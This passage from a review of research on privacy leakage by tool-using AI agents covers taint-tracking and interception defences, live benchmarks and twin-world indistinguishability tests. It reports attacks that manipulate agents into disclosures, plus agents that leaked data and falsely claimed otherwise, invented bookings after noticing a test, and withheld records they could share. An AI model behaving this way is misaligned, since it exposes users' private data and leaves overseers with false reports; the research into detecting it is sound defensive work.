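| Scenarios with influence that the system found | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| The same, where influence showed only in the agent's action | 92.5% | 42.5% |

The F1 score, which combines the first two rows, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES. In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, paraphrasing or storage in memory had changed the material's form. Most of its 16 false alarms involved outputs on the same topic as the source, or facts the model could have produced without the source.

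#### How fair is the comparison?

Cai and colleagues used FIDES as a detector, although its designers built it to block calls. A system that blocks any call that untrusted material might have influenced will flag many harmless runs.

The low detection rate is harder to explain. In FIDES, the choice of tool carries the context's label, and the rule about untrusted data checks that label. If a web page changes only which tool the agent picks, the rule should still block the call. The version in the comparison may not have worked this way. It also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it wasn't working properly there. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. In the other 16, it found 67.5% of the real cases.

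The results are therefore better evidence that NeuroTaint can detect influence on actions than that FIDES can't. They also cover only untrusted material. A designer could mark Ines's receipt as a source and use the same method to check whether the assistant would have refused Thursday without it, but the experiment didn't measure how well this works for private data.

NeuroTaint also can't undo a disclosure. Its audits took a quarter of a second per run on average, but Paul already has his answer by the time the audit finishes. An audit could still help a designer find actions that need a rule, such as always checking with Ines before turning down a meeting.

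### Who decides what to release?

A useful assistant has to tell people things it learned from private records, so somebody has to decide when to loosen a label. The right decision depends on the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to post a comment on a software issue saying that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while the context may already contain untrusted text.

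The software could treat the user's request as permission. Costa and colleagues describe a version of this called robust declassification. It allows private data to leave if nothing untrusted could have influenced the agent's decision, on the assumption that the release is then intentional. This helps against attackers, but nobody attacks Ines's assistant. If it overshares while following her request, the rule allows the release as if she had intended it.

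A designer could instead allow only small releases, such as yes-or-no answers, but 15 such answers are enough to identify one birth date among 25,000 possible dates.

The agent could also ask the user for approval every time. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that people may approve requests they don't understand. Ines might well approve a message that mentions only an address.

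#### Moving the check into code

Many privacy defences rely on the agent's own model to decide what to disclose. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) show that this can fail when an outsider presents a disclosure as routine work and the model doesn't notice a privacy decision. When a detailed prompt required the agent to verify identity and obtain consent, such requests still extracted 44% to 76% of the protected items.

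Their alternative, FlowSeal, puts the check in software that intercepts every outgoing tool call. The software tracks which protected records the agent has read. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks those to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it calls a separate model, which receives only the protected records and the proposed text and returns "safe" or "blocked". The agent can also request permission from the records' owner to share them.

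With FlowSeal, the same kinds of request extracted 0.5% to 2.3% of the protected items. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% with Wang and colleagues' PrivacyChecker and zero with FlowSeal, but the test counted only facts that appeared word for word.

In FIDES, the model proposes a tool call, and ordinary code compares the call's labels with the policy before the call can run. Persuading the model that a disclosure is routine doesn't change the labels. Shim and colleagues contrast FlowSeal with FIDES, claiming that the model performs all the policy enforcement in FIDES, but the FIDES paper contradicts this. They didn't run FIDES on their tests, so their results don't show that it would fail.

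#### What the model still decides

FlowSeal's guarantee does not cover mistakes by the separate model. The researchers showed how much depends on that model by changing one part of the system at a time. The middle column gives leakage under one of their attacks, and the last column covers ordinary requests that needed no private information.

| Version | Protected items leaked | Ordinary requests completed |
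|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Interception, but the answer is always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Interception, but the answer is always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Code ensures the check runs, but a model still has to get the answer right. When the software always returned "safe", interception made little difference to leakage. When it always returned "blocked", the agent couldn't complete any requests, because every recipient was unknown and the owners didn't respond when asked for permission.

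The separate model's task is easier than that of the agent's own model, since it compares two texts and doesn't see the conversation, where someone might mislead it. But it checks each outgoing call on its own, and Shim and colleagues acknowledge that a fact split across several calls could pass every check. FlowSeal probably wouldn't stop the Alder Street message either. If Ines has listed Paul as someone who may receive the receipt, the message discloses nothing that the system is meant to keep from him.

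The system also often withheld information it should have shared. In another test, an outsider had a legitimate reason to ask for private records, and the owner would agree if asked. FlowSeal's agent shared the records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four defences based on prompts or model-based filters. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, but that can't easily explain the whole difference. FlowSeal's agent asked about three quarters as often as the agents with consent-checking prompts but shared the records only about half as often.

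## What would an adequate test of a whole run have to measure?

To learn how often Ines's assistant reveals her treatment to Paul, a tester would have to let it do the whole job many times and check everything Paul receives. No published test does all of this, but several do parts of it well.

### Whole runs, one observer at a time

A run should count as leaking to Paul if anything he receives reveals the secret, including the assistant's reply to a later question from him. The test should also cover series of runs, because Paul may learn nothing from one message but notice after a month that Ines is never free on Thursdays. CIMemories pools all the recipients, but a test of a series needs a separate running record for each recipient.

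The tester has to decide beforehand what each observer may learn. Guo and colleagues listed, for every protected item, the people who should not receive it, and their judge had to name the leaked value, its destination and the step at which it left. This let them compare the routes that leaks took. On average across agents, calendar items were the most likely to leak, and WhatsApp was the most likely place for them to end up when the agent could write there. A tester who read only the emails would have missed many of these leaks.

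The judge also needs to know what the observer already knows. For Paul, that includes the receipt and the directory. Without them, the judge would probably pass the Alder Street message.

### Recorded histories or live agents?

Recorded histories, like those in PrivacyLens, make a test easy to run and repeat. Every model gets the same history, so differences between models can't come from what each one happened to find. But Ngong and colleagues object that the agent under test doesn't produce its own history, so the test can't show whether it would have opened the receipt.

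A live test shows this, but its results are harder to reproduce. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent choose its own steps in simulated apps whose contents the tester controls. Recorded histories then help with diagnosis, because the tester can stop a run just before a leak, change one thing, such as the privacy instruction, and see whether the leak still happens.

#### The same test in two countries

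*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint live test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes wrote 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker. In one, an assistant updates a customer on a late laptop without naming the supplier. In another, it passes a customer's request to two partner companies that are each allowed to know different things.

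Each institute built its own version of the test and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in all. The agents mostly used local copies of real software, which also contained material irrelevant to the task. A fourth model played the user. With a different prompt, it also judged each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed an API key.

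The table gives the range across the three models.

| Tasks written by | Run by | Safety criteria met | Runs that met every safety criterion | Runs fully safe and fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | 80.0–100% | 51.7–100% | 16.7–58.3% |
| Singapore | Korea | 82.4–99.6% | 47.5–98.3% | 15.0–35.0% |
| Korea | Singapore | 84.6–92.7% | 36.5–60.0% | 19.2–36.4% |
| Korea | Korea | 80.2–91.2% | 38.0–52.9% | 18.3–31.7% |

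The models met most of the criteria, but many runs failed at least one. A test that reported only the share of criteria met would therefore make the agents look much safer than a user would find them. On the laptop task in Singapore, two models met every correctness criterion in all ten runs but failed at least one safety criterion in each.

A failed safety criterion isn't always a leak. One criterion required the agent to invite five named people to a meeting and nobody else, so an agent that forgot one of them would also fail.

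Baek and colleagues stress how much the two institutes' results differed. Most of the difference was in correctness. For the same model and tasks, the share of fully correct runs differed by up to 23 percentage points, and the share of fully safe runs by at most 7.5. Each figure comes from about 60 runs, so a gap of 7.5 points could easily be chance. The safety averages were therefore fairly similar when a second team rebuilt the test, though results on individual tasks may have varied more.

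### What really happened at each step

The record of a run has to come from the software, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In one refund task, a customer's file contained risk flags that only a supervisor should see. The agent reasoned that it must not share them, listed them in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had spoken to the customer "without revealing internal risk flags".

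In a flight-booking task, an agent said it could see that a payment had gone through, though the browser still showed the payment form. It then put two flights in the user's calendar, using reservation details it had never seen. A judge that relied on the agent's account would have counted the booking as a success.

#### Leaks the agent had no chance to make

A run can also leak nothing because the agent never reached the secret. In another task, an agent had to summarise software issues without repeating the credentials in them, but it read only their titles. The judge called this safe. A human reviewer said the criterion didn't apply, because the run hadn't tested the agent's discretion.

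Both answers are useful. Nobody learned the credentials, so the run belongs in the leak rate as a clean one. But it shows nothing about what the agent would do after reading them. A test can keep these apart by splitting the leak rate in two:

chance of a leak = chance that the agent obtains the secret × chance that it leaks the secret once obtained

This requires a record of what the agent read as well as what it sent. Guo and colleagues' rates for each app measure the second factor, since they count only protected items that the agent had read in that app. Ngong and colleagues record what is appropriate at every stage, so they can trace a leak in the final message back to an overly broad search or a tool that returned too much.

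#### Agents that notice the test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a simulation. Baek and colleagues found explicit signs of such recognition only in the flight-booking task. When a booking site failed to open, one agent wrote that it was in a demo or test environment, invented a reservation and added it to the calendar. But this finding covers only agents that stated their suspicion.

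The simulated user caused problems too. When one agent couldn't confirm a booking, the model playing the user made up a reservation number and flight times. In about 5% of the runs in Singapore, the simulated user started acting as an assistant, though most of these conversations soon recovered.

#### Errors by the judge

People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. But each run had about 11 criteria, so in Singapore people and the judge disagreed on at least one criterion in 8.3% of the runs checked. Guo and colleagues found that a person and their judge disagreed in 4 of 50 cases on whether a task had leaked.

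Errors this common could outnumber the real leaks when leaks are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, it would flag about 30 of 3,000 runs by an agent that never leaked. People can reject false alarms by reading every flagged run, but they also need to read a sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many leaks the judge missed.

### Task success and run length

A leak rate means little without the task success rate, since an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to leak. Guo and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, which leaked most often, completed 99.0% of its tasks, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, which leaked least often, completed 97.1%. Leaking was clearly not necessary to complete the tasks. A fuller report would also give the share of runs that completed the task without a leak, which readers can't calculate from the two separate rates.

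To measure how run length affects leakage, a tester should run the same tasks under several step limits, not just sort finished runs by length. For each step, the results should show how many runs were still going without a leak and how many of those leaked at that step. Runs that hit the step limit should be listed separately.

Goel and Gurevych varied the limit, as did Priyanshu and colleagues, but neither study gives a clear answer.

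### The twin-world test

In a twin-world test, the tester runs the agent in two situations that differ only in the secret and checks whether an observer can tell them apart. Unlike the methods discussed so far, this doesn't rely on anyone recognising a disclosure, so the tester needs neither a list of revealing words nor a ruling on each message. It also gives the tester a way to estimate noninterference. *AgentSecBench* (2026) used games of this kind to evaluate agents. He, Hou and colleagues later applied the idea to everything an agent does on a task in *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026), and also used it to train agents.

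The game has three steps:

1. The tester writes one task and two versions of the user's private facts. Ines might be busy on Thursday afternoons in both versions, with a receipt from a clinic in one and from a pottery studio in the other.
2. A coin flip decides which version is true, and the agent does the whole task in that world.
3. The observer receives its view of the run and both versions of the facts, and guesses which version was true.

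The score is the distinguishing advantage:

advantage = |2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1|

The observer's advantage is 0 if the observer can only guess and 1 if the observer is always right. An observer who is right 78% of the time has an advantage of 0.56.

If the assistant tells Paul only that Ines is busy until four, he gets the same message in both worlds, so he learns nothing about the reason. If it gives the address from the receipt, an observer with the directory can tell the worlds apart, even though neither message mentions health or pottery.

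#### Why it covers channels nobody listed

Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the probabilities of every possible view in the two worlds. The total variation distance, TV(*P*₀, *P*₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event. The best possible observer guesses correctly with probability:

½ × (1 + TV(*P*₀, *P*₁))

No observer's advantage can therefore exceed the total variation distance. Anything an observer infers from a view, such as a pattern in the agent's refusals, can't distinguish the worlds better than the view itself does. If the distance is zero, no pattern in the view reveals the secret, including patterns the tester didn't think of.

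A score based on one channel has no such guarantee. He and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfectly private view and one that leaks everything through another channel can receive the same score. The full guarantee holds only if the recorded view contains everything the observer receives. If the tester doesn't log response times, the test can't detect a leak through them.

The twins also share every fact that the task requires. A shopper who wants cheap gloves has to reveal that, and the test doesn't count it as a leak because it is the same for both twins.

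#### What a shop could tell

He and colleagues built a simulated shop whose own assistant asks about the customer's health, family, work or money. The user's request mixes product requirements with unrelated private troubles. The agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B. A larger one, Qwen3-32B, used everything the shop received to try to tell the twins apart.

The observer had an advantage of 0.56 without a privacy instruction to the agent and 0.62 with one. In runs that a judge had passed as clean, the advantage was 0.23 without the instruction and 0.29 with it, though only the 0.29 was clearly above zero.

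In one of these runs, the user had mentioned a collapsed pension fund, and the agent told the shop that the customer was retired and had financial difficulties. The judge put the probability of a leak at 0.2%. But it was instructed to flag any private circumstance revealed "fully or in part" in the log, and this looks like one. The gap between the two measures may therefore be partly due to a poor judge.

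Nearly all of the observer's advantage came from the agent's messages to the shop's assistant. Its searches and the products it viewed revealed almost nothing. The test would count leaks through an agent's behaviour, but this experiment is not evidence that such leaks are common.

#### Training on the measure

He and colleagues then used the test as a training signal. A frozen copy of the agent's model reads the shop's view and both sets of private facts, and estimates how strongly the view favours the true world:

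ℓ = log Pr(view in the true world) − log Pr(view in the twin world)

The agent's reward is its task success minus 0.5 × ℓ, with ℓ limited to between 0 and 3. In a harder version of the shop, the agent has to tell the shop's assistant at least half of the requirements to find a suitable product, so it can't protect privacy just by staying silent.

The advantages in the table are in points out of 100. Neither observer took part in the training.

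| Agent | Task success | Advantage of Qwen3-32B | Advantage of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.6% | 80.9 | 53.9 |
| Removes unneeded details from the request first | 35.2% | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Trained for task success only | 87.7% | 91.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained with a penalty for revealing queries | 91.2% | 86.3 | 60.0 |
| Trained with the twin-world reward | 83.8% | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The twin-world reward cut Qwen3-32B's advantage from 80.9 to 3.1 points while task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%. Training for success alone raised success even further, so protecting privacy reduced the gain by about four points rather than causing it. The penalty for revealing queries, adapted from Gurung and colleagues' PA-DR, failed here because the agent leaked through its messages, which the penalty doesn't cover.

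A reward based on an ordinary judge also worked with enough training. It left an advantage of 50.8 points after 60 training steps, but only 2.3 points after 120, when task success was 95.1%. In this shop, the twin-world reward worked faster but was not clearly better in the end. Each method had only one training run, so small differences mean little. When the task was to write a single message, the twin-world reward reduced the advantage only from 59.1 to 19.4 points.

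A twin-world test needs an honesty check, because an agent could also pass by telling the same lie in both worlds, which would reveal nothing. He and colleagues had a judge check the trained agent's messages for invented circumstances, and it found none.

#### Several sessions

The theory also limits what an observer can learn from *n* independent sessions:

advantage after *n* sessions ≤ √(2*nh*²), where *h*² = 1 − Σ√(*P*₀(*v*) × *P*₁(*v*))

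The sum is over all possible views *v*, and *h* is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart the two worlds are. The limit therefore grows with the square root of the number of sessions.

The advantage itself can grow faster than that from its starting value. Suppose an agent names the secret in 1% of sessions in one world and otherwise behaves identically in both. The best observer's advantage is 0.01 after one session and about 0.08 after eight, nearly eight times as much. This is consistent with the theorem because the formula's limit for eight sessions is 0.28.

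In the experiment, the advantage against the trained agent rose from 4.5 points after one session to 9.4 after eight. Those sessions were independent. An agent with a memory could carry information from one session into the next, in which case the formula wouldn't apply.

#### What the test can get wrong

A weak observer understates leakage. In the table, gpt-oss-120b's advantage was 27 points lower than Qwen3-32B's against the same undefended agent. A low score might therefore mean only that the observer missed something. He and colleagues also trained an observer on each agent's views. Its advantage was 86.3 points against the undefended agent and 0.2 against the trained one, which is better evidence that the trained agent leaked little. But *PACE* (2026) points out that a finite number of observations can't establish noninterference for everything an agent might do.

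The test can also overstate leakage if the twins differ in anything besides the secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran such a test on 244 pairs of conversations in which nobody had disclosed the protected value. A classifier predicted which member of a pair was which from 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as counts of tool calls. After five turns, its predictions were correct 56.6% of the time, an advantage of 0.13 on the scale used here.

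But the researchers had always generated the original conversation before its twin, so the classifier might have detected the order. They concluded that the result wasn't evidence of a leak. Generating the pairs in random order would have removed the problem.

The choice of twin determines what the test measures. If Ines has treatment in both worlds but for different illnesses, the test can't show whether Paul learns that she is having treatment at all. In the shop, every private detail changed at once, so the score doesn't show which detail leaked. The tester must also change every trace of the secret. If Ines's receipt changes but an email from the clinic stays in both worlds, the assistant may mention the clinic in both, and the test will miss that leak.

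### Would anyone guess?

The observer in a twin-world test knows the two possibilities in advance, but Paul may suspect nothing. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a recipient would guess a secret unprompted. They gave assistants the stored memories of ten fictional users and routine jobs such as booking a hotel. In some cases, the memories included records that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble, none of which the assistant needed to reveal to do the job. Another model read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes.

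Some guesses will be right by luck, so Huang and colleagues repeated each job with the sensitive records removed:

inferred leakage = rate of correct guesses with the records − rate without them

All five assistants in the table had an instruction not to overshare. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies leaked.

| Assistant | Reply named the attribute | Recipient inferred it |
|---|---|---|
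| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Many of the clues came from help that nobody had asked for. For example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might request a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would meet the same need and reveal much less.

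The gap between the columns is partly due to a narrow definition of naming. A reply counted only if it contained a word from a short list, so "carrying insulin" didn't count as naming diabetes, though most judges would probably call it a disclosure. The comparison with a control is still sound. *InferPriv* uses it to score single replies, but a tester could apply it to everything an observer receives in a run.

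### How many runs?

The formula for independent steps also works for independent runs. To rule out a leak rate of *p* or more per run with 95% confidence, a tester needs this many runs without a leak:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Ruling out a leak rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 runs with no leaks, or about 4,700 if one run leaks. If the judge catches only 80% of leaks, 3,000 runs with none reported rule out only rates above about 0.125%.

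In the joint test, the average time per run ranged from 28 to 791 seconds, depending on the task, the model and the institute. At those rates, 3,000 runs done one after another would take between about a day and four weeks. Running them in parallel would save time but would not reduce computing costs, and a judge would still have to assess each observer's view.

Repeating a few tasks doesn't help much, because leaks cluster by task. Guo and colleagues ran 936 tasks five times each. If some tasks always leak and the rest never do, finding no leaks in any of those runs would rule out only leak rates above about 0.3% for new tasks. The tasks must also resemble what people ask for, because three thousand clean runs on calendar errands wouldn't show how often an agent leaks when it handles medical billing.

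Twin-world tests need far more runs to detect rare leaks than a judge that reads each message. If an agent names the secret in one run in a thousand and otherwise reveals nothing about it, the best observer's advantage is 0.001. Distinguishing this from chance by counting correct guesses would take nearly four million runs. In 3,000 runs, the judge would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such leak, and would probably recognise it. The twin-world test is better at detecting a faint hint that appears in most runs, which a judge may let through every time.
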